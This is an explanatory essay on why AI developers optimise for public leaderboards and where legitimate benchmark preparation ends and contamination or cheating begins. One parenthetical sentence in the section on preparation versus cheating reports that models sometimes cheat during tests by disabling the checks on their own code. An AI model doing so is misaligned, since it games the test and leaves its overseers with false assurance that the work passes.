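# Benchmark gaming without wrongdoing: why AI developers optimise for public leaderboards

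## What is a public leaderboard, and what does a developer gain by ranking high?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. Both matter commercially because companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and outsiders compare the companies by those scores. A developer can raise a score by improving the model in general. It can also choose training data, model variants and which results to publish with the test in mind, often without breaking any rule. The second approach is known in slang as benchmaxxing, usually as an insult.

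One much-quoted benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Technology executives recite their MMLU scores to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A question in the MMLU format might ask for the pH of hydrochloric acid at 0.01 moles per litre and offer four answers: (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 7, (D) 12. The model picks a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key and awards a point only for B. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right, so blind guessing gives about 25%.

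Questions like this one make up the test set. Researchers try to keep them out of the training data, the examples a model learns from, because a model that has seen the test could score well by recalling the answers. A language model learns in stages, and the developer chooses the data for each one. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or solutions that a program can check. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand worked chemistry problems.

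*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) describes two main forms of leaderboard. Static leaderboards rank models on fixed questions like the one above. In an arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine the ranking.

### From fixed training data to free training data

Benchmarks used to come with a training set as well as a test. The practice took hold in speech recognition in the late 1980s, with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that first appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988, had separate training and test portions. DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped to bring on a long shortage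 of AI funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Charles Wayne, who managed the speech programme at DARPA, had researchers take a common test twice a year. Some objected at first, but *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) recounts that the same people were soon testing themselves every hour.

ImageNet followed the same pattern on a larger scale, with 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom. Researchers then competed on ImageNet for most of a decade, and its ranking of models held up surprisingly well. A later group built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it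 from scratch, they got the same ranking. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science more through their rankings than through their scores.

The fixed training set probably helped. If every model learns from the same images, a difference in score has to come from the model's design or training method, which researchers wanted to compare.

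Language model benchmarks typically supply only the test and leave the training data to the developer, as *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out. Two developers can therefore reach the same MMLU score, one with a broadly stronger model and the other with a weaker model that has been trained more on multiple-choice science questions. *Leaderboard Incentives* calls this extra training "training on the test task" and says explicitly that it need not be a sign of cheating. Outsiders have trouble telling the two models apart because companies keep the training data of the leading closed models secret, a difficulty that *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) also raises.

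### Who reacts to rank

Chen and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, assume that ranking higher on a leaderboard brings a developer more users and visibility. The evidence for this is patchy, and its quality varies a good deal by audience.

A high rank may help a developer win customers. Gordienko and colleagues write that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it themselves. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven named recommendations from peers as their main method, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Only those who work on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the state of the art. Eight junior academics do not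 represent corporate buyers, and a peer's recommendation may itself be based on a leaderboard, so the interviews do not rule out an indirect effect of rank.

In *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the consultancy Futurum Group reports a survey of 820 corporate decision makers from the first half of 2026. Their leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). Both measures apply to systems already in use, so a buyer who cares about productivity may still use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist.

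Usage data are better evidence. OpenRouter is a service through which app builders send requests to many different models, so they can switch models easily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three months of its daily records, from January to April 2025, and found that demand for existing models persisted anyway. If customers simply followed rank, they would leave whenever a new model took first place. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combined OpenRouter records with arena results and found that usage spread across more developers as the top of the ranking grew more crowded. Neither result covers people who use ChatGPT or a similar app directly. Among app builders, at least, the top-ranked model does not take the whole market, though ranking first may still be enough to get a model tried.

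The most suggestive case involving investors dates from July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model placed third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and overtook GLM 5.2, from the rival Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1%, and those of MiniMax, which made a model ranked nearby, fell 17.1%. Taboga (2026), who reports these figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats them as descriptive only, because those days overlapped with an earnings season, a wider fall in semiconductor stocks and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Share prices also cannot separate the effect of Kimi K3's higher ranking from the effect of new competition for Zhipu's customers.

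The better-known shock of January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, is weaker evidence that rank affects share prices. Taboga attributes part of the fall to claims about how cheaply DeepSeek had trained the model, which threatened demand for chips. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed around those dates, but this shows a reaction to releases in general, regardless of which model ranked first.

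Analysts explicitly cite rank when they assess AI developers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note written before the stock market listing of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave the company 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing a lead of 10.6 percentage points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. This does not establish how much the lead added to the price anyone paid.

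Journalists have reported benchmark scores for years, at first largely as the companies presented them. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) collected examples, including a boast by Google's chief executive that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and Mark Zuckerberg's reply that Meta's latest was already around 82. The article was sceptical, and scepticism has since become common in the specialist press. After Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) warned readers not to conclude from the published scores alone that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding agents, though those scores put it ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

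Governments were the first audience for benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as having begun as a tool for making funding decisions, and DARPA's speech tests fit that description. Governments are now mainly interested in the tests themselves. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported a US deadline of 1 August 2026 for new standards of AI testing. That deadline shows concern about measurement, but it doesn't show that governments favour the top-ranked company. A researcher choosing an employer might well prefer the top-ranked laboratory, but this is only a plausible guess.

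The broadest claims about the benefits of ranking high tend to have the weakest support. Darius Emrani, whose company Scorecard offers a platform for evaluating AI systems, argued in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *The Benchmarks Game* (2025), that top scores bring investment, corporate contracts and the attention of programmers. Emrani's main example was the software company Sonar, which bought the coding system AutoCodeRover after it achieved strong results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The idea that the score caused the purchase is Emrani's interpretation. Academic papers can make similar claims on nearly as little evidence. Hays, Li and colleagues write in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat arena rankings as a credible signal of quality. They cite one item for each group: a Tom's Guide article on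 Claude taking the top spot, a Barron's article on DeepSeek and the stock market, and an Alibaba post about the company's own high ranking.

Developers' own spending may be a better guide to whether they have an incentive to rank high. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). A developer only has to expect a benefit from ranking high to have that incentive, and spending on the score is a sign of that expectation.

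### A reward for rank

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 observation about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England. He noted that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. People in AI usually quote a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

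Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. Developers targeted ImageNet for years, and it still ranked models usefully. If every developer inflates its score by the same five points, the scores are misleading but the ranking doesn't change. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models gain more from preparation than others, and free training data makes such uneven gains much easier to achieve.

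It also matters that the reward attaches to rank. Suppose three models score 88.0, 87.6 and 80.0 on MMLU. If customers paid by the point, an extra half point, about 70 questions, would be worth the same to all three developers. If they pay for position, the half point lifts the second model into first place and earns the third model nothing at all. The developer of the first model, which has not changed, loses its lead. Chen and colleagues write the payoff to developer *i* as

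*U*ᵢ = *R*(rank of *i*) − *c*(*e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is benchmark-specific effort, meaning work that raises this one score without a comparable gain in general ability, and *c* is its cost. *R* is the reward for a given rank, and a lower place never earns more than a higher one. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher. In the extreme case, winner-take-all, only first place earns anything. General ability affects the payoff only through the score, and the value of a small gain in score depends almost entirely on how close the nearest rival is.

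Models near the top of a leaderboard are often very closely matched. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model in the best-known arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. Arena scores are also relative, as Raman and colleagues stress, so a developer can fall behind if its rivals' models improve and its own doesn't.

Gaps this small can be due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that when a leaderboard ranks noisy scores, the top model tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its ability even if every developer is scrupulous. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Chance doesn't favour any particular company, though, and adding questions reduces its effect. Developers' own choices are harder to deal with. A company may give its model extra practice on the kind of question in the benchmark, or try several variants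 privately in an arena before publishing one. Either practice can distort the ranking, even though the company can truthfully say it never trained on a test question.

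## Where does legitimate preparation end and cheating begin?

A developer who truthfully says that its model never trained on a test question has denied only the worst practice. Several others lie between that and simply building a better model, and researchers disagree about where acceptable preparation stops. Three tests help to place each practice: whether a rule forbids it, whether the developer discloses it, and whether it helps people who use the model for anything besides the benchmark. (Models also sometimes cheat by themselves during a test, for instance by disabling the checks on the code they write, as Reiter describes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, but that is a fault in a model's behaviour and a separate subject from how developers prepare it.)

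### From copying the test to improving the model

Training on the test set means training a model on the questions that will determine its score, for example by fine-tuning it on MMLU's questions and answers before testing it on MMLU. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcut-taking by AI agents, calls this the "cardinal sin" of evaluation in machine learning.

Knowingly using contaminated data is slightly different, because the developer didn't seek out the test questions. They were in material collected for some other purpose, and someone noticed them but kept them. If an engineer finds forty MMLU questions in a collection of chemistry exercises, and the team trains on the collection anyway because filtering would delay the work, it has still trained on part of the test.

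Contamination is careless when nobody notices that benchmark data has entered the training data, although a reasonable check would have caught it. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) recounts two cases from OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that a bug in a filtering script had let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. Later, parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, got into GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI stopped evaluating the model on it. That was the right response. If OpenAI had found the overlap and published the score without comment, it would have moved from carelessness to knowingly using a contaminated benchmark.

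Training on paraphrased test items is harder to judge. A rewritten version of the acid question might ask for the pH after a chemist dilutes hydrochloric acid to one hundredth of a mole per litre. The wording is new, but the answer is still 2. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count this as contamination because they define the term as any leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test question.

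Training data can contain close equivalents of test questions without any copying. The study *Soft Contamination* searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for exercises equivalent in meaning to test questions. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise that many Python teachers will have set without ever hearing of MBPP.

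Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains without using the benchmark's own questions. A developer might commission thousands of new four-option science questions, one of which asks for the pH of 0.001 molar nitric acid. If the benchmark has a similar question with a different answer, memorising the answer 3 won't help the model, but it will have practised the method and the format.

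Developers can make general improvements to a model without knowing anything about the benchmark. For example, training a larger model on more text raises its MMLU score along with its performance on nearly everything else.

The three tests give roughly these answers, though individual cases vary:

| Practice | Does a rule forbid it? | Does the developer disclose it? | Does it help users outside the benchmark? |
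| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the test set | Yes, by universal convention | Almost never | Hardly |
| Knowing use of contaminated data | Yes, by the same convention | Rarely | Hardly |
| Careless contamination | Yes, but with no agreed standard of care | Sometimes, after discovering it | Hardly |
| Training on paraphrased test items | Yes if someone copied them; unclear if they arose independently | Rarely, and the developer may not know | Sometimes |
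| Training on the test task | Usually not | Sometimes, in general terms | Depends how closely the test resembles real use |
| General improvement | No | Often in part | Yes |

More serious cheating does not necessarily raise scores more. Palavalli and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, extra pretraining on test examples, and gave another copy an equal number of fresh examples of the same kind. After fine-tuning, the two often scored about the same, though fine-tuning directly on the test examples beat both. With a model that small, at least, a developer could gain about as much from practising on similar examples, which is permitted, as from pretraining on the test itself.

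### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet's organisers kept the answers to their test images on a server, which returned an error rate when a team uploaded its predictions. They allowed only two submissions a week because a team could tune its model to the test by submitting repeatedly.

In June 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition challenge announced that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed about 48. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised and dismissed the researcher who had led the team.

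The extra attempts could have mattered. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.82% for Google's best result. On a test of 100,000 images, the luckiest of 200 equally good models with unrelated errors would beat their average by nearly 0.2 percentage points. Versions of one model make similar errors, so luck would help less, but a team that adjusts its model after each result can gain more than it would by luck alone.

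The organisers didn't accuse Baidu of training on the test images, but the server's replies were enough to leak information. *BAITBENCH* lists such repeated queries as one of three ways test data reaches a model, along with samples from a common source in both the training and test sets, and near-copies of test items in the training data. Baidu's conduct clearly fails the first two tests, because it broke a numerical limit and spreading the submissions over dozens of accounts hid the breach.

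MMLU has no limit on test attempts, because its answers are public. A developer can privately score 200 versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta's private testing of many variants in an arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025 drew similar complaints, although the arena's policy allowed it. Baidu committed misconduct because it broke ImageNet's rule, but repeated testing does much the same statistical harm where no rule exists.

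### Why training on the test task may not be malpractice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and wrote that the practice "is not a malpractice". Their argument begins with the gap between how models are trained and how they are used. A user wants an answer to a question, but a model that has had only pretraining may follow one question with another, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Much of the work of building a useful model is closing this gap, and developers can hardly do that without some idea of which tasks the model will face. Stability AI, for example, rewrote part of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering.

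A developer can fully obey the rule against training on test data and still prepare a model for the exact sort of question on the test, because the rule only governs which examples the model may learn from. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a broader rule, since outsiders can only partly detect what a model was trained on. They would rather give every model the same task-specific training before scoring it.

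The 1968 Olympics offer an example of legitimate preparation. They were held in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres, and runners who had trained at altitude at home were better prepared for the conditions. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare.

Comparing a benchmark to a race slightly overstates the benchmark's value. A runner who copes well with thin air deserves to win a race in Mexico City because the race itself is what matters, whereas an MMLU score matters only as evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. Preparing for the test conditions can weaken that evidence even when every developer is free to prepare, since some will prepare more than others.

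Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that the practice is acceptable "or, at least, unavoidable". The second claim doesn't support the first. Being unable to detect a practice is a good reason not to ban it, but the practice may still do harm. They found in their own experiments that it badly distorts comparisons between models.

The argument from ordinary engineering is stronger, but it only justifies preparing a model for what users will ask of it. Users ask models to answer questions, but outside exam revision they rarely ask them to choose a letter from A to D. The argument is therefore strongest when a benchmark resembles real use, and it weakens as preparation focuses on features found only in the test.

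### How teachers prepare pupils for tests

Education researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer. In 1951, more than two decades before Goodhart, the test designer E. F. Lindquist warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching.

In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) identified seven ways in which teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder, or find more effective methods, all of which should produce real learning, at least up to a point. They can also reallocate time towards tested material, align lessons with the test's content, coach pupils in the test's incidental features, or cheat. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, still list coaching, reallocation and cheating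 among the unintended results of holding schools to account by test scores.

Reallocating teaching time to tested topics can inflate a score even when every right answer is genuine. Suppose a course gives equal weight to algebra and geometry, but the test covers only algebra. A class that has mastered 60% of each subject scores 60%. The teacher then moves lessons from geometry to algebra, and the class's mastery rises to 80% in algebra and falls to 40% in geometry. The test score rises to 80%, although average mastery of the course is still 60%.

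Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives each skill two weights. The test weight is how strongly the score responds to the skill, and the inference weight is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. In Koretz's example, geometry has a test weight of zero and an inference weight of one half. Reallocation inflates scores when it moves effort from skills like geometry, which matter to the conclusion, to skills with a higher test weight.

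Coaching is different because it focuses on features that matter to the test but hardly at all to the conclusion drawn from the score. Koretz's example is a preparation book that advised pupils to memorise common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does so can answer the usual test questions without understanding the theorem, so the score overstates even the one skill it appears to measure.

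In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz argued that aligning teaching with the content officials have declared important offers too little protection against score inflation. Even a well-designed test samples only part of what matters, and teachers can neglect the rest. Koretz wrote in Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, in a testing programme built around the state's own standards. He also stressed that teachers can inflate scores only if they know something about the coming test. Public benchmarks meet that condition, since they are about as predictable as a test can be.

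Most of this carries over to AI. More computing power and better training methods correspond to more and better teaching. Adding mathematics data before a mathematics benchmark is a kind of reallocation, and drilling a model on lettered options is coaching. The term "training on the test task" covers both, which is a weakness because adding good mathematics problems and teaching a model to pick letters have rather different value to users.

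But the comparison with schools fails in several places. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, so teaching more algebra means teaching less of something else. Developers also face limits on computing, but they can often add practice material with little effect on the rest of a model's training, so a score can rise with no visible loss elsewhere. Schools also have a curriculum, however imperfect, that helps settle what a mathematics score should represent. Nobody has written one for a general-purpose chatbot, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a given skill is central or incidental.

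Developers also decide which benchmarks to put in their launch announcements, whereas a school usually can't choose which state test to take. A teacher who obtains this year's questions in advance has normally already done something wrong, but anyone can download MMLU. For developers, the offence is training on the questions, which is much harder for an outsider to detect.

### Cases near the line

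Training on synthetic exercises is often hard to classify as preparation or cheating. Suppose a developer has one model write 50,000 multiple-choice science questions in the style of MMLU and trains another model on them. If the first model works from a list of topics, this is training on the test task. If the developer shows it real test questions and asks for variations, the supposedly synthetic questions may be paraphrased test items. The first model may also have memorised test questions during training, so it can produce copies even when the developer's instructions are careful. Sainz and colleagues raised this worry about training on the output of closed models that show signs of contamination.

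The evidence is mixed on whether such exercises help users. The *Soft Contamination* study fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, even on the half that the model had not practised. On a separate benchmark of detective stories, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original 28%, so the model seems to have learned little beyond how to do well on MuSR. When the researchers did the same with the Python problems in MBPP, accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%. They had not expected this, and suggested that the rewritten problems were varied enough to require some general learning. A developer who knows only that its exercises imitate a benchmark can't tell which result to expect.

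Some benchmarks come with a public training split, examples that their creators released for training. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included parts of the training splits of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. Palavalli and colleagues hold that fine-tuning on a task's training set is clearly not contamination of its test set. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, where they call training examples that turn up in pretraining data "task contamination". They argue that a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by recognising a familiar pattern.

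These positions are closer than they look. Sainz and colleagues point out that using the training split does not distort comparisons with other models that also used it. It does undermine a claim that the model solved the problems without prior practice. OpenAI's choice was therefore legitimate, but readers needed its disclosure to interpret the GSM8K score. Prior practice is no drawback for someone who only wants school mathematics problems solved.

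The line is harder to draw when developers buy training data from contractors. A developer might pay an outside firm for 2,000 programming tasks resembling those in a well-known coding benchmark. The firm's staff have seen the public tasks and are under pressure to deliver close matches. No general rule forbids the purchase, and well-made programming tasks may be among the most useful training data a developer can buy. But if the developer asks for close imitations and then declines to compare them with the test, it can't reasonably blame the contractor for copies.

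Comparing training tasks with benchmark items is practical for a data set of about 1,500 tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages, retrieved near-duplicates, and then assessed whether tasks with different wording posed the same problem.

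Test questions can also enter the training data by accident, when researchers evaluate a chatbot by typing the questions into it and the company later trains on its users' conversations. These conversations often won't include the correct answers. Palavalli and colleagues generally don't count questions without answers as contamination, though they accept that seeing them can improve a score. A company that knows researchers test its product this way can exclude such conversations, so repeated accidents are harder to excuse than the first.

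### Negligence, disclosure and the public record

If only deliberate copying counts as cheating, a developer does best by not checking its training data for test questions and filtering them out. It then benefits from any that are there and can truthfully deny intent. Reiter thinks commercial incentives encourage this, because model vendors treat benchmarks as marketing, and their valuations rise on good scores but don't fall when academics question them. This is Reiter's impression, given without figures, but the incentive is plausible.

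The objection holds against careless contamination. It is much weaker against training on the test task, which requires no test questions and so leaves nothing for a filter to detect. Arguments defending training on the test task shouldn't be used to excuse careless contamination.

A developer's duty to avoid contamination is a matter of degree. Sainz and colleagues consider it unrealistic to avoid all contamination, because nobody can know in advance every test that researchers might use, but they do expect builders of language models to keep well-known benchmarks out of their training data. At a minimum, then, a developer should filter its training data for any existing benchmark whose score it plans to advertise, since it chooses those benchmarks itself and can't claim not to have known about them.

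Searching for identical strings of words no longer seems enough, since researchers showed in 2023 that a paraphrase gets past such a filter. But filtering by meaning can remove too much. Every MBPP problem has an equivalent somewhere in Olmo 3's data, and a developer that removed them all would delete ordinary programming lessons that benefit its users. In such cases it seems better to keep the lessons and report the overlap.

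Few developers have reported how much their training data overlaps with benchmark test data. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, a position paper, examined 30 models and found information on this overlap for only nine. Four of the nine had openly licensed training data, which lets outsiders measure the overlap. Developers have commercial reasons for keeping data secret, but they can publish overlap figures and their method without releasing the data.

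Openness also puts developers at a disadvantage. *Soft Contamination* found that a data set used in Olmo 3's post-training contained exact copies of 70% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developer had reported results. The copies could be found only because the data were public. A closed model with the same flaw would have kept its score and reputation, which is a reason to ask every developer for disclosure rather than rely on volunteers.

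Benchmark scores can mislead even when companies filter all the test questions out of their training data. Suppose company A trains its model on 100,000 new multiple-choice questions and scores 91 on MMLU, while company B spends the same money on making its model better at long conversations and scores 89. Both filter properly and report their scores accurately, so neither has broken a rule, but a reader who concludes that A's model knows more may be wrong. When a few dozen companies each choose their own practice material and which benchmarks to advertise, the public record can mislead in ways that none of them intended.

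A developer can still be at fault for how it advertises a score, even if it did nothing wrong by training on multiple-choice questions. If company A writes that its model scored 91 after extensive practice on similar questions, readers have the information they need. But if it calls the model the world's most knowledgeable because of those two points, it invites a conclusion that it has good reason to doubt.

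The people who run benchmarks share some of the responsibility. Ho and Polikoff argue that designers of school tests should anticipate how officials will use the scores, and should not leave accountability for others to handle later. The same applies to benchmark maintainers who know that companies will advertise the rankings. They can ask each developer how it prepared its model and print the answer beside the score. No developer can do that for the whole table, and one that discloses its preparation alone may look worse than its rivals.

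## How do ordinary data choices come to fit a benchmark?

Much of the benchmark preparation that a developer could disclose begins as routine engineering, by people who may never discuss how to beat a particular test. A data team must choose trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. It can't afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate collection and wait to hear from users, so it trains small models on different collections, scores them on standard benchmarks and keeps the data that produced the best scores. Each choice carries a little information about the benchmarks into the training data, even if a filter has removed every test question.

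### Choosing a mixture by its scores

The pretraining mixture is the proportion of web pages, code, academic papers and other sources in a model's training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Google and Meta chose the mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. These are early documented cases of fitting the mixture to benchmarks.

The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of that name from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on different random mixtures of training data. Models this small can't answer most benchmark questions, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. For each task, it then fitted a formula that predicted this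 measure from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks.

The winning mixture had a far larger share of science and software pages than the web does. Among programming languages it favoured Python over Java, which is unsurprising because HumanEval and MBPP consist of Python problems. When the team tested the web mixture with larger models, the average score improved, but 13 of 54 tasks got worse. When the team switched to benchmarks that emphasised question answering, mathematics or programming, the procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability.

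Poolside, which builds coding models, describes a similar system in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained about 60 small models on different blends of more than 50 groups of data. It used the results to optimise the mixture, which it then tried on a model with 3 billion parameters. Scores on the benchmarks used in the optimisation were between 5% (MMLU) and 54% (a test of predicting a program's input) higher than with a mixture designed by hand. Scores on three benchmarks left out of the optimisation also rose, by 16% to 39%. But the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell by 6.8%, and scores on three tests of common sense fell by about 1% each, losses that may be worth accepting in a coding model.

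Filtering web pages for general quality can have the same effect. One popular filter, DCLM-Baseline, was trained to recognise good pages using explanatory Reddit posts and a set of chatbot instructions. Its creators chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks. An Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), explicitly used benchmarks as the target. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to the training examples of ten standard benchmarks, kept roughly the top tenth, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

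That model averaged 66.5 on the ten benchmarks, against 64.8 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2, against 46.3. A developer who looked only at the first ten would have picked the model that had the lower average on the other 39. Leaked test questions don't explain the advantage on the ten benchmarks, because in smaller runs, removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points.

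### Picking the wrong mixture in good faith

Suppose a team has room for one more source of data. Mixture A adds encyclopaedia passages followed by short quiz questions, which raises the benchmark score by 5 points and performance on users' tasks by 0.5. Mixture B adds repair manuals and long troubleshooting threads, which leaves the benchmark score unchanged but raises performance on users' tasks by 2. Users would gain four times as much from B, but the team can measure only the benchmark, so it picks A. Nobody has gamed the benchmark, and a spot check with users might even confirm that A was an improvement.

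If the team makes the same choice five times and the gains add up, the benchmark score rises by 25 points and performance on users' tasks by 2.5. Picking B every time would have raised performance on users' tasks by 10 points.

The problem also appears when the options are less lopsided. Suppose the candidate data sources have two independent effects, one on general ability and one on the benchmark alone. Both effects follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 point and 2 points respectively. The benchmark score reflects their sum, while users notice only the general part. General ability then accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, since 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will beat the average candidate by about 4.2 points on the benchmark, but on average only a fifth of that, about 0.8 points, will be general ability. A team that could measure general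 ability directly would gain about 1.9 points of it. Trying more candidates raises both the score and general ability, but on average the score rises five times as much, so the gap between them widens.

Real teams select data at about this intensity. For mathematics alone, the *Olmo 3* team considered 25 data sources in 80 trial runs and kept five. The team developed the wider data mix for that stage of training in five major rounds, and the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 in the first to 57.1 in the fifth. The team may well have found better mathematics data, but those scores alone can't show how much of the rise was a general improvement in mathematics rather than a closer fit to the benchmarks.

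Using many benchmarks helps a good deal. In the example above, averaging 16 benchmarks with unrelated quirks would cut the benchmark-only effect from 2 points to 0.5. The winning candidate would then improve general ability by about 1.7 points, close to the best possible 1.9. When the Apple researchers selected pages to match the 39 other benchmarks, their model slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten standard ones, 65.0 to 64.8, although none of the ten had been a target. Adding targets made little difference up to about five and then helped steadily. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also reports that data mixtures tuned on one set of benchmarks had the best average on others.

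The averaging works only if the quirks are unrelated. If all 16 tests use lettered options, practice with lettered options raises the scores on all of them.

The Allen Institute set four benchmarks aside and did not run them on Olmo 3 until its release. On the mathematics tests that guided development, the version with 32 billion parameters roughly tied with Meta's older and larger Llama 3.1 70B, at 61.9 to 62.0, but it trailed by 10.7 points on the mathematics test set aside. In programming, its lead grew from 3.4 points on the tests used in development to 10.0 on the one set aside. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle much, but it suggests that a single model's fit to the benchmarks used in development can vary by subject.

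### Data in the form of the test

Instruction data consists of requests paired with good responses. Developers used to save it for post-training, but around the end of 2023 some began adding it to pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, an earlier Olmo model and the open model MAP-Neo as cases. Olmo 3 received its instruction data in midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. About 5% of those tokens came from Flan, a collection made by putting examples from existing benchmarks into templates. The team included Flan because it had raised question-answering scores in trials.

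Developers have good reasons to include instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining. In one comparison, models trained on a mix with this material did better on every group of tests than models trained on a mix without it. But the team kept such material out of the main pretraining stage, partly because its "outsized impact on evaluation results" would have made other data sources hard to judge. A small amount of data in the right form can apparently hide the differences that a team is trying to measure.

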